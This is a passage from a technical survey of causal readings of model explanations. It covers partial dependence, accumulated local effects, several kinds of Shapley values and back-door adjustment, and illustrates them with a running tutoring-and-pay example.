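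The forest's natural direct plot was identical to its partial dependence plot, and Loftus and colleagues proved that this always happens. Setting an attribute may change the attributes it affects, but the direct plot returns each of these to its observed value. This leaves the original case with one entry replaced, which is the same input that an individual conditional expectation curve uses. The direct plot takes each case's own observed value as the reference point, whereas Pearl's average formula starts every case at the same x*, so the two averages can differ if f contains interactions.

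The result does not depend on the causal graph, since the reset undoes whatever the graph would have changed. If the attribute affects no other input, its direct effect is also its total effect, and partial dependence shows both. (This is the situation in which Zhao and Hastie read partial dependence as back-door adjustment.)

Direct and total effects can also have opposite signs in real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells and used a published causal graph of how the proteins influence one another. Raising the protein PKA increased the predicted level of another protein, p44/42, when the other proteins could change in response, but lowered it when they were held fixed.

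### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence has the drawback that it feeds the model combinations of inputs that never occur. Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) in 2020 to avoid this, and Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the definition for a smooth f:

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz,

with z running from the input's lowest value up to x. At each z, one takes the average slope of f among cases that really have that value, then adds up the slopes along the range.

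With a finite dataset, the analyst divides the input's range into intervals that hold about the same number of cases. For each case, the analyst moves the input from the lower end of its interval to the upper end, holds the other inputs fixed and records the change in the prediction. The analyst then averages the changes within each interval, adds up the averages interval by interval to form the curve, and shifts the curve to have mean zero. No case moves further than the width of its interval, so f is evaluated close to the data.

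The pay predictor has slope −1 in tutoring everywhere, so its ALE curve also has slope −1. ALE differs from partial dependence when inputs interact. In the earlier model f = x₁ · x₂, where the two inputs are always equal and average 0, both partial dependence curves are flat. The model's slope in x₁ is x₂, which equals z when x₁ = z. Accumulating this slope gives z²/2 for each input, so the two ALE curves add up to the actual prediction, z², up to a constant.

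Zhao showed that ALE also has a causal reading. If X₁ is either 0 or 1, the ALE difference between the two values is

E[f(1, X₂) − f(0, X₂) | X₁ = 0],

while the natural direct effect is

E[f(1, X₂(0)) − f(0, X₂(0))].

The formulas agree if X₂ has the same distribution among cases that happen to have X₁ = 0 as it would if someone set X₁ to 0 for every case. This requires that nothing confounds X₁ with X₂. Identifying the natural direct effect on a real outcome requires two more no-confounding assumptions, but both hold automatically for a prediction. For a continuous input, ALE adds up the natural direct effects of many small steps.

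The remaining assumption can easily fail. Suppose that half of all students have a tutor (X₁ = 1) and that a model multiplies X₁ by a motivation score, X₂. Having a tutor doesn't change the score, but motivated students seek out tutors, so the score averages +1 among students with a tutor and −1 among the rest. The ALE difference is −1, the average score among students without a tutor. But the average prediction would be the same if everyone had a tutor as if no one did, so the effect is 0, and the partial dependence difference is also 0. In the pay example, the lottery rules out this kind of confounding.

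### One prediction function, two causal stories

Neither kind of plot can show a total effect, because the total effect depends on more than f and the data. Zhao's example with random signs, in which the model returns X₂, shows this.

Flipping the real X₁ does not change the predictions if the two attributes are unconnected, but it changes every prediction by 2 if X₁ helps determine X₂ through the equation X₂ = X₁ · X₂′, where X₂′ is an independent random sign. Both cases use the same program and produce the same distribution of data, because X₂ is +1 half the time whatever X₁ is.

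Half of the predictions go up and half go down, so the average effect of X₁ is zero in both stories. Even if we set X₁ at random, we could not tell the stories apart by observing only the two inputs and the prediction, because the stories differ only in what would have happened to individual cases.

Average effects can also depend on the causal structure. Suppose two normally distributed attributes, X₁ and X₂, each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, and the model again returns X₂. If X₁ causes X₂, through X₂ := 0.5 · X₁ + noise, raising X₁ by one unit raises the average prediction by 0.5. If X₂ causes X₁, or a third attribute causes both, the effect is 0. All three structures fit the same data equally well, though here an experiment on X₁ would distinguish the first structure from the other two.

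### Building the arrows into a neural network

Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated a neural network as a structural causal model with no arrows between the inputs, so they could measure only direct effects. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) adds connections between the input units to match a known causal graph. If education affects job role, for instance, a connection runs from the education unit to the job unit.

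Training alternates between two phases. The first freezes the new connections and trains the rest of the network as usual. In the second, the network receives real values only for inputs that no other input causes, and it generates the remaining inputs through the new connections. This phase trains all the connections together. A penalty keeps the generated values close to the real ones. The researchers then calculate total, direct and indirect effects by setting an input and letting the change spread, assuming no unobserved confounders.

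They tested the method by comparing its total effects with reference values calculated by adjusting for other variables. On simulated data with three inputs, the average error was 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the earlier method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Most of the improvement came from an input that affects the outcome only through the other two. The error for that input fell from 0.09 to 0.04, and removing its outgoing connections raised the error back to 0.08.

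On the protein data, the new method's average error was 0.22, against 0.71 for the earlier method and 0.32 for causal Shapley values, which use a causal graph to divide a prediction among its inputs. On lung cancer data, the new method scored 0.54 and causal Shapley values scored 0.56. This difference is negligible because the new method's score varied by about 0.33 between runs.

These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because the earlier one was not meant to measure total effects. The evidence on indirect effects is limited, because Reddy and colleagues checked them only on the simulated data. There, their method's average error was 1.67, against 1.72 for causal Shapley values, and a second measure of error slightly favoured the Shapley values. They also describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but by their own definitions this need not be true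 for a nonlinear network.

They argue that a network must contain connections between its inputs for anyone to identify indirect effects in it. That is true of the network alone, but Loftus and colleagues identify indirect effects for any predictor by using a causal model separate from it. This approach also works on a model already in use, whereas retraining produces a new model to explain.

### What an analyst must know about the attributes

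To find the total effect of one attribute, the analyst needs to know which other inputs respond to it and how. The analyst doesn't need to know what causes the real outcome, or how inputs that the attribute doesn't affect are causally related to each other. Some relations are known by definition, as when one input is the square of another.

If the attribute was assigned at random, the analyst doesn't need a graph. In the tutoring lottery, students with one more unit of tutoring have predictions that are 1 higher on average, which is the total effect. The trial also yields the natural effects. To get the direct effect, the analyst changes T from 0 to 1 in the files of students with T = 0 and reruns the model. Pearl shows that such a trial is generally not enough to find the natural effects on a real outcome, because nobody can treat patients while making them take the aspirin they would have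 taken untreated.

Without a trial, the analyst can try several assumptions. Suppose that tutoring raises the score by c units, where c is uncertain. The total effect on predicted pay is then −1 + 2c, which is positive only if c is above 0.5, so the school can know the sign without knowing c exactly. Loftus and colleagues did something similar for the salary model by drawing the range of curves between a causal graph in which income affects funding and one in which it doesn't. The range covers only the causal models that someone thought to include, so, as they point out, it is not a confidence region.

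Another option is causal discovery, in which software infers the graph from data. One widely used program, the PC algorithm, tests which attributes are independent of each other once others are held fixed. Loftus and colleagues ran it on breast tumour data and used the resulting graph to explain a random forest that classified tumours as benign or malignant. The algorithm linked cell size and cell shape but could not determine the arrow's direction. The researchers tried both directions and no arrow, and the apparent total effect of cell shape depended noticeably on the choice.

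The LiNGAM software tutorial *Causal Effect on predicted variables* shows how to estimate the effect of each input on a regression model's predictions with a few lines of code. The program relies on a causal graph, which it either learns from the data or takes from the user, so any mistakes in the graph carry over to the estimates. In the tutorial's example, which uses data on cars, the number of cylinders has the largest effect.

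In a simulation by Loftus and colleagues, such a mistake made the plots misleading even for a predictor of the correct form. An attribute X affected the outcome directly and through two mediators, M₁ := X³/2 + noise and M₂ := X³/4 + noise, and the outcome was M₁² + M₂² − X²/2 plus noise. They then reversed the arrow between X and M₁. Because M₁ no longer responded to X, the total effect lost the X⁶/4 term that runs through M₁ but kept the X⁶/16 term that runs through M₂.

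### Whether an unused input can have an effect

Some researchers prefer the input effect because mistakes in the graph can distort total effects. Zhu and Apley say they aim to measure direct effects, and they hold that an input that appears nowhere in f should have zero importance. A total effect breaks this rule whenever an attribute the model doesn't use influences one it uses.

A total effect can also be small because large effects cancel. If c is exactly 0.5 in the tutoring example, the total effect is zero, although the model responds strongly to both inputs. If the school then changes its tutoring so that c changes, the effects no longer cancel. Pearl gives a related example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which promote clots, so its total effect depends on how likely women are to become pregnant, while its direct effect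 stays the same.

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, reply that an explanation should reflect why inputs go together. Suppose two videos on a platform are identical because someone copied the first without permission. Gao and Zhao would give all the credit for their content to the original. If a model takes only the copy as input, the input effect of the original is zero, even though all of the copy's content came from it.

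They also call most existing explanation tools "ultimately associational". That is too harsh a description of partial dependence, which does show a direct effect on the prediction, but they are right that such tools cannot use the fact that one video is a copy of the other.

I think the choice depends on what someone is going to change.

A bank needs the direct effect to find out whether its program reads the postcode field, but a student deciding whether to sign up for tutoring needs the total effect, because the direct effect of −1 would be a poor basis for that decision.

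When inputs are tightly linked, the total effect has another advantage, which is that it can be the same for rules with different input effects. The rules 2S − T, S + A and T + 2A have different input effects for tutoring, but one more unit of real tutoring raises all three predictions by 1, because the score S stays equal to T + A and so also rises by 1.

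## Dividing one prediction among its inputs with Shapley values

Input effects and total effects describe what happens when something changes. Someone who has just received a prediction often wants to know instead why it was so high or so low. For example, the pay predictor f = 2S − T returns 3 for a student with one unit of tutoring and a test score of 2, while the average prediction is 0. The student might ask how much of the gap of 3 comes from the tutoring and how much from the score.

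The most common tool for such questions is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a team earns among its members. SHAP, the scoring method that Flaxman and colleagues tested, applies the Shapley value to predictions.

### Averaging over orders

Suppose an analyst starts knowing nothing about the student and fills in the inputs one at a time. The expected prediction moves from the average, 0, to the actual prediction, 3, and each input gets credit for the change that occurs when the analyst fills it in. That change can depend on which inputs the analyst has already filled in, so the Shapley value averages it over every order.

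Let v(G) stand for the expected prediction when only the inputs in a group G have the student's values. This is the value function, which most papers write as v(S). With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(G and i) − v(G) ],

where the sum runs over all groups G that leave out i, and |G| is the number of inputs in the group. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of G come before i. Two inputs have only two orders, so tutoring's share of the predicted pay is

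φ(tutoring) = ½ [v(tutoring) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(score)].

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, call efficiency, linearity, nullity and symmetry. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the difference between v(all) and v(none). Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares. Nullity means that an input that never changes v gets a share of 0, and symmetry means that two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal shares.

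Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation because n inputs form 2ⁿ groups. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for dividing up predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 inputs, or about a million groups. With more inputs, programs usually sample some of the orders or groups. A special algorithm computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees.

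### What to put in place of a missing input

A trained model won't run with an input missing, so to compute v(tutoring), the analyst needs a score from somewhere. There are three main ways to get one:

- **Marginal:** draw the missing inputs from their overall distribution, v(G) = E[f(x_G, X_rest)].
- **Conditional:** draw them from cases that share the known values, v(G) = E[f(X) | X_G = x_G].
- **Causal:** draw them from the distribution they would have if someone set the real attributes to the known values, v(G) = E[f(X) | do(X̃_G = x_G)].

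For the student with T = 1 and S = 2, all three agree that v(none) = 0 and v(both) = 3. They disagree about the groups in between. (The numbers below assume that tutoring and ability follow the same normal distribution.)

If the analyst knows only the tutoring, the marginal method fills in an average score of 0, so v(tutoring) = 2 · 0 − 1 = −1. Students who had one unit of tutoring score 1 on average, so the conditional method gives 2 · 1 − 1 = 1. The causal method also gives 1, because a lottery assigned the hours and giving a student one unit of tutoring raises the score by 1.

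If the analyst knows only the score, the marginal method fills in the average tutoring, which is 0, so v(score) = 4. Among students who score 2, tutoring and ability each account for half the score on average. Their average tutoring is therefore 1, and the conditional method gives 4 − 1 = 3. Setting a score directly does not change the tutoring that came before it, so the causal method also gives 4.

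| Method | v(tutoring) | v(score) | Tutoring's share | Score's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | −1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Conditional | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Causal | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Each pair of shares adds up to 3. The model, the student and the formula for averaging over orders are the same throughout, yet tutoring's share can be negative, positive or zero. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a researcher who reports "the Shapley value" of an input without naming the value function has not said which quantity it is.

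Some programs skip the averaging and fill in one fixed set of reference values, which raises the same problem. Suppose f = x₁ · x₂ and both inputs are 1. If both inputs are 0 in the reference case, each gets half the credit. If the reference case instead has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, x₂ gets all the credit, which is equally correct for that comparison.

### Credit for an input that the program ignores

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional averages. Those are hard to estimate, so their software approximated them with marginal averages, as if the inputs were independent. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional averages more closely. Janzing and colleagues argue that this made the method worse, because the marginal average was already the right quantity.

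Their argument uses the model f = x₁. Its two inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, and its average prediction is 1/2. When both inputs are 1, conditional averages give v(x₂) = 1. Each input then adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 1/4. With marginal averages, v(x₂) stays at 1/2, so x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0.

The conditional result is consistent with nullity, even though the second input never changes f. Nullity rules out credit only for inputs that don't change v, which the analyst chose. The second input does change v, because it carries information about the prediction.

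If the aim is to describe the program, x₂ should get no credit in the example, because the program never reads it. Frye and colleagues instead aim to avoid absurd combinations of inputs, such as a person in census data who has never married but whose relationship is "husband", so they use conditional averages. They trained a neural network on the census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The marginal values showed that the network depended more on marital status than on relationship. The conditional values for the two were equal, because the inputs carry almost the same information. An auditor checking which fields the network uses would want the marginal values.

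### Root causes and four causal structures

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree that conditional averages can credit the wrong input, but they also object that marginal averages capture only direct effects, so a genetic marker that works entirely through other inputs gets no credit. To compute their causal values, they fill in the missing inputs with the values those inputs would take after an intervention on the real attributes.

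To compare the methods, they describe four causal structures that produce the same data. In each, the model ignores X₁ and returns f = βX₂, both attributes average 0, and X₂ averages αx₁ among cases where X₁ = x₁. Learning that X₁ = x₁ therefore changes the expected prediction by αβx₁. The table shows how much of that change goes to X₁. The full prediction is βx₂, and the rest of it goes to X₂.

| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
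| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| A third variable causes both | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Each causes the other | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

In their example of the first structure, X₁ is the season, X₂ is the temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals. For the last two structures, they use obesity and sleep apnoea, which might share a genetic cause or might each make the other worse. Only the causal values depend on the structure, and X₁ gets credit in exactly those structures where changing it would change X₂.

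Heskes and colleagues also split each share into a direct and an indirect part. When an input joins the group, the direct part is the change in the prediction from setting that input to its value while the remaining inputs keep their distribution. The indirect part is the further change when the distribution of those remaining inputs shifts in response.

Tutoring gets a causal share of 0 because its direct and indirect parts average −1 and +1. If tutoring joins before the score, the direct part is −1 and the indirect part is +2, because tutoring raises the score by 1 and the score has a weight of 2. If the score joins first, the direct part is still −1, but the indirect part is 0 because the analyst has already fixed the score. This happens in half of the orders, so the average indirect part is half the natural indirect effect of +2.

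Heskes and colleagues tried their method on a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and the causal values credited both season and temperature, in different amounts for each day.

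Heskes and colleagues prefer this explanation for a psychological reason. They cite a theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal, and what is normal for December depends on the season. This is plausible, but the rental data can't show which explanation is right, and Heskes and colleagues say user studies are still needed.

### Causes before effects

Frye and colleagues had earlier proposed another way to use causal knowledge. Their asymmetric Shapley values give up symmetry but keep the other three properties, which lets the analyst weight some orders more than others. Usually the analyst keeps only the orders in which known causes come before their effects.

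Their argument against symmetry concerns inputs that carry the same information. If two attributes completely determine each other, symmetry forces them to share the credit equally. An analyst who knows which one causes the other may want to give the cause all the credit.

If tutoring comes first, its share for the student is v(tutoring) − v(none) = 1, and the score's share is 2. The conditional and causal methods give the same numbers here because of the lottery. Tutoring's share is now the total effect of moving this student from average tutoring to one unit.

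Frye and colleagues also allow the reverse order, for explanations that favour immediate causes. In that order, their conditional averages would give the score 3 and tutoring 0.

For the census data, the asymmetric method put age, sex, race and native country before the other eight inputs. Sex had a fairly small share under the symmetric method but the largest under the asymmetric one, because it helped predict marital status, occupation and working hours. It accounted for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. That is more than it sounds, because the model was right 85% of the time, and always guessing the larger income class would have been right 76% of the time.

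The analyst needs to know only part of the causal order to use this method, and it can be easier to compute than ordinary SHAP values. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) presents an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time in some settings where computing ordinary SHAP values is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known for them.

However, if the asymmetric method uses conditional averages, it can still give a share to an input that has no causal effect on the prediction. For example, a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea, and a model might use only apnoea. Neither condition comes before the other, so the method keeps both orders. Learning that a patient is obese shifts the expected prediction, and obesity gets half of that shift as its share, although treating the obesity would not change the apnoea. An analyst can fix this by using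 causal averages along with the restricted orders.

Heskes and colleagues raise another objection that applies even then. Suppose a model returns 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal (the XOR function), and the inputs are independent and each is 0 or 1 half the time. Take a case where the prediction is 1. When only one input is known, the other is equally likely to match it or differ, so v = 1/2 until both are known. Whichever input comes second gets the whole increase from 1/2 to 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/4.

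Suppose the analyst draws an arrow from the first input to the second but gives it a strength of zero. The data and the model are unchanged, but the first input must now come first in every ordering, so its share drops to 0 and the second input's share rises to 1/2. Symmetric causal values stay at 1/4 each because they depend on how strongly one input affects another, not on whether there is an arrow between them.

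This is a serious weakness when the analyst is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph. It matters less when events have a clear order in time, as season and weather do. Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric values may be preferable in such cases. But the order alone doesn't justify giving the earlier event no credit in the XOR example, where the prediction depends equally on both inputs.

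### Working from a partial causal order

Few analysts know the full causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask for a rough order of groups of inputs and a judgement about why the inputs within each group are correlated. If the reason is a common cause, setting one input does not change the others in its group. If the inputs affect each other, the others respond as they do in the observed data. Under these assumptions, analysts can calculate every causal average from ordinary conditional distributions. In the bike example, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The package *shapr* (2025) computes conditional, asymmetric and causal Shapley values from this kind of information.

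Having to put the inputs in a rough causal order can force the analyst to make false claims. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, used the method to explain a neural network that moves a lever with a robot arm. The desired angle of the lever has no causal connection to the other inputs, but the software required it to have a place in the order, so they put it first and assumed that the software would find almost no indirect effect. The order also implied that the arm's joints affect the gripper, which they say is not necessarily true.

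When the arm was pushing the lever, the causal values gave more credit to the joint angles, and the marginal values gave more to the gripper's distance from the lever. These inputs carry much of the same information. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because the network controls the joints. But they looked at only three moments of the robot's work and judged the explanations by intuition, so the comparison is better evidence that the methods differ than that either one is better.

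### Dividing the real outcome

All the shares so far divide a prediction. In 2022, Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values, which divide the expected outcome under intervention:

v(G) = E[Y | do(X_G = x_G)].

The names are easy to confuse, and some researchers use "causal Shapley value" for both. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that one targets the prediction and the other targets the outcome.

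In the tutoring example, pay is Y = S + A. Giving a student one unit of tutoring raises both the expected score and expected pay to 1. Setting the score to 2 makes expected pay 2, since average ability is 0. Setting both also gives 2, because tutoring affects pay only through the score. Tutoring adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5. The score adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is 1.5.

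These shares add up to 2, while the prediction and the student's actual pay are both 3. The missing 1 is the student's ability, which the predictor recovers as S − T. But if someone sets the score to 2 by hand, the score no longer gives any information about ability, which stays at its average of 0. So do-Shapley values do not in general divide up a prediction, even when the prediction is perfect.

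Shares of a real-world outcome are also harder to estimate than shares of a prediction, because an analyst can run a model on new inputs but can't rerun the world with them. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a model of salaries in which age affects education and education affects seniority. To find v(education), the average salary if everyone had a given level of education, the analyst takes the average salary at that level for each age, then averages over the ages of the whole population. Using only the ages of people who have that education would be wrong, because education doesn't change age. Holding seniority to its overall distribution would also be wrong, because education does change seniority.

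Each group of inputs may need its own formula of this kind and its own fitted models, and the number of groups doubles with each new input. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single structural causal model with the known graph until it reproduces the data, then set variables in it and simulate the outcome. The learned equations may differ from the real ones, but this doesn't affect identifiable quantities, because the graph and the distribution of the data determine them completely. The guarantee requires a correct graph, a flexible enough model, and enough data, including examples of every combination of values.

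Checking whether every group is identifiable would also take a long time. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, proved that checking each input by itself is enough. If the effect of intervening on each input alone is identifiable without assumptions about the form of the equations, then so is the effect of intervening on any combination of inputs.

The tutoring example fails this check. The lottery identifies the effect of tutoring, but ability is a hidden common cause of score and pay, so the effect of the score isn't identifiable from the graph and data alone. We computed the shares of 0.5 and 1.5 from the known equations. If we added the assumption that the equations are linear, the lottery would be enough to identify the score's effect. One more unit of tutoring raises the score by 1 and pay by 1, and all of the increase in pay goes through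 the score, so one more point of score must raise pay by 1.

### An exact algorithm

Witter and colleagues also found a faster way to compute do-Shapley values exactly, by avoiding the many interventions that are redundant. For example, tutoring affects pay only through the score, so setting both tutoring and the score has the same effect on pay as setting the score alone. The algorithm sorts groups of inputs into classes with the same value and evaluates each class once. The smallest group in each class, called an irreducible set, contains only inputs that can affect the outcome without going through the others in the set.

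If there are r such sets, d inputs and e arrows, and one evaluation of v takes time q, the total time is at most proportional to r(d + e + q). Depending on the graph, r can be as low as d or as high as 2ᵈ. In graphs that Witter and colleagues learned from 156 real datasets, r was often well below 2ᵈ.

When there isn't enough time to evaluate every class, a related method estimates the shares from as many different classes as the budget allows. In experiments, one version of this method had the lowest error throughout, and the error fell to the limit of numerical precision once the budget reached r evaluations. Standard estimators still had errors with twice that budget, because they kept sampling groups from classes they had already sampled.

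This accuracy is relative to a causal model, not the world. The researchers learned a graph and equations from each dataset and treated them as the truth when scoring the estimates. They also chose datasets small enough to check every group. The algorithm removes most of the numerical error, but any mistake in the graph remains.

The saving also depends on the target being the outcome rather than the prediction. If a model uses every input, each input has a direct arrow to the prediction, so no intervention is redundant. For example, setting the score to 2 gives an expected prediction of 4, and also setting tutoring to 1 lowers it to 3.

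### Other causal scores

*CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) applies causal averages to a model's performance over a whole dataset. Its value function measures how small the model's average error is when it has only some of the inputs, and the Shapley formula divides the improvement among the inputs. Like the method of Heskes and colleagues, it requires only a rough causal order.

"CAGE: Causality-Aware Shapley Value for Global Explanations" says that an input with no causal influence on the outcome gets a value of zero, but this is true only of influence on the model's prediction. Suppose a disease causes a symptom and a model predicts the disease from the symptom. Knowing the symptom reduces the model's error, so CAGE gives the symptom a positive value, even though it has no effect on the disease.

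*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the graph with the PC algorithm and estimates how strongly each input affects the outcome. It weights each input's causal Shapley value by this strength, then rescales the results so they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. This is meant to give less credit to inputs that are merely correlated with the outcome.

The rescaling can change one input's score when the model changes only how it uses another input. Suppose two independent inputs each add 1 to a prediction, and the first has three times the causal weight of the second. Their scores are then 1.5 and 0.5. If the model changes so that the second input adds 5 while the first still adds 1, the first input's score rises to 2.25. This contradicts Ng and colleagues' statement that their final scores keep SHAP's consistency property, under which a score may not depend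 on such changes.

### Why a share is not an effect

Sarpong and Commey list three causal claims they found in published applied papers: that an input caused the prediction, that raising the input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of the input's share, and that an input with a bigger share matters more for the real phenomenon. They say standard methods support none of these claims without strong further assumptions.

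The irrelevant copy has a conditional share of 1/4 even though the program never reads it, so it is a counterexample to the claim about causing the prediction.

The claim about the real phenomenon fails for the pay predictor, even though its predictions are perfect. The marginal shares are −1 for tutoring and 4 for the score, which suggests that tutoring lowers pay and that the score matters much more. In the structural equations, one more unit of either raises pay by 1.

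For a linear model, an input's marginal share is its weight times its distance from the average. This share can differ from the effect of a one-unit change, even though it is computed by changing the program's inputs. The student's score is 2 points above average and has a weight of 2, so its share is 4, but one more point would raise the prediction by only 2. A student with average tutoring would have a tutoring share of 0, although changing tutoring by one unit would still change the prediction by 1.

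Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which a model adds two independent inputs that can each be 1 or 2. Both are 2 in the prediction being explained. If the first input is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%, their shares are 0.1 and 0.5. But lowering either input to 1 would reduce the prediction by 1. The unequal shares make sense as an explanation of why this prediction is above average, since a common value explains less of the difference than a rare one.

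When inputs interact, an input's share doesn't determine the effect of changing it, even when combined with the distance from the average. In the XOR example, each input has a share of 1/4, but flipping either one changes the prediction by 1. Sarpong and Commey describe the marginal value as showing how the prediction would change if someone forced the input to its baseline value. But replacing one XOR input with a random draw lowers the expected prediction by 1/2, twice the input's share. The share is smaller because it also averages over orders in which the other input is missing.

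An input's causal share can be 0 even when the input affects the prediction. For a student with t units of tutoring, tutoring adds t to the expected prediction if it comes before the score and subtracts t if it comes after. Its share is the average of the two, which is 0 for every student. But adding one unit to the tutoring entry in the student's file lowers predicted pay by 1, and giving the student one more unit of real tutoring raises it by 1.

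## When the model's response equals an effect on the real outcome

In the tutoring example, one more unit of tutoring or one more point of test score raises a student's later pay by 1. The pay predictor, 2S − T, predicts every student's pay exactly, yet its prediction falls by 1 with one more unit of tutoring and rises by 2 with one more point of test score. But a model's response can also match the effect on the real outcome. Whether it does depends mostly on which inputs the model receives and how those inputs got their values.

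### A formula for programs and for outcomes

Let X be the input of interest and C the model's other inputs, so that the partial dependence of X is

PD(x) = E[f(x, C)].

In 1993, Pearl published a formula for calculating the effect of an intervention from ordinary data, called back-door adjustment:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_C[ E[Y | X = x, C] ].

The inner average is the average outcome among cases with X = x and a given value of C. The outer average runs over the values of C in the whole population. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the two formulas are the same if the model has learned this inner average, so that f(x, c) = E[Y | X = x, C = c]. The partial dependence curve then shows the effect on the real outcome, if Pearl's formula is valid for this choice of C.

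In the medical example of Bareinboim and colleagues, resistant patients always survive with the drug and survive 70% of the time without it. Other patients always die with the drug and survive 30% of the time without it. Suppose a model receives both the drug and resistance as inputs and learns these four rates. A quarter of the population is resistant, so the partial dependence is 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0 = 0.25 with the drug and 0.25 · 0.7 + 0.75 · 0.3 = 0.40 without it. The difference of −0.15 is the drug's true effect. A model that receives only the drug learns the raw survival rates, 74% with the drug and 32% without it, so its partial dependence is 0.42 higher with the drug.

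The raw comparison is biased because it averages over different people in the treated and untreated groups. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, write it as the adjustment formula, except that each group's outcome is averaged over the distribution of C in that group. Adjustment uses the same distribution of C for both.

### The back-door criterion

Pearl's formula is valid if C satisfies the back-door criterion, which has two conditions:

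- **No descendants:** X does not affect any variable in C, directly or indirectly.
- **Blocking:** C blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

A path can follow arrows in either direction. The set C blocks a path if it contains a mediator (→ M →) or a common cause (← Z →) that belongs to C. C also blocks a path if it contains a collider (→ K ←) and neither K nor anything that K affects belongs to C.

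To see why both conditions matter, split the effect of the intervention by the values of C:

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_c P(c | do(x)) · E[Y | do(x), c].

If X does not affect C, then setting X does not change the distribution of C, so P(c | do(x)) = P(c). If C also blocks the back-door paths, then among cases with the same C, the average outcome is the same whether X happened to equal x or someone set it to x, so E[Y | do(x), c] = E[Y | x, c]. Substituting both equations gives the adjustment formula.

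An analyst doesn't have to measure a confounder if another measured variable blocks the back-door path it creates. In the medical model, the only such path is drug ← hypertension ← resistance → survival, and adjusting for either resistance or hypertension blocks it. A hospital that can't test for resistance could therefore still find the effect of −15 percentage points with a model that receives the drug and hypertension.

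Adding an input to the model can block one non-causal path between X and Y but open another. In a graph that Zhao and Hastie discuss, Z is a common cause of X and Y, and also a collider on the longer path X ← V → Z ← W → Y. Including Z blocks the path X ← Z → Y but opens the longer one, so the model also needs V or W. Because partial dependence averages over all the other inputs, choosing the model's inputs also means choosing C. Most people who build predictors choose inputs for accuracy, without considering whether they satisfy the criterion.

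### Consistency and overlap

Wang and colleagues describe further assumptions that must hold even when the graph is correct. One is consistency, which means that a case with X = x has the outcome it would have had if someone had set X to x. This requires "setting X to x" to mean one definite thing. A well-known problem case is the effect of obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, on heart disease. People can get below 30 through exercise, surgery or illness, which affect the heart differently. A model's curve for body mass index mixes these effects and may not describe any one of them.

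One case's treatment must also not affect other cases' outcomes. Vaccines violate this assumption because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others. Tutoring might also violate it if employers pay according to rank, because tutoring one student could raise that student's pay even if tutoring everyone would change no one's pay.

Overlap matters for the effect on the real outcome, although the input's effect on the prediction does not require it. If X never takes the value x when the other inputs equal c, the data contain no examples from which to learn E[Y | x, c], and the model has to extrapolate.

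### Testing the criterion on tutoring and score

The pay predictor fails the criterion for both of its inputs. When X is tutoring, C is the test score, which is a descendant of tutoring. When X is the test score, C is tutoring, and the path score ← ability → pay stays open because ability is not one of the model's inputs.

Other choices of inputs give other answers. The table shows the best predictor of pay for each choice, with the share of the variance in pay that it explains:

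| Inputs | Variance explained | Response to tutoring | Response to score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutoring | 20% | 1 | – |
| Score | 90% | – | 1.5 |
| Tutoring and score | 100% | −1 | 2 |
| Tutoring and ability | 100% | 1 | – |
| Score and ability | 100% | – | 1 |
| True effect on pay | – | 1 | 1 |

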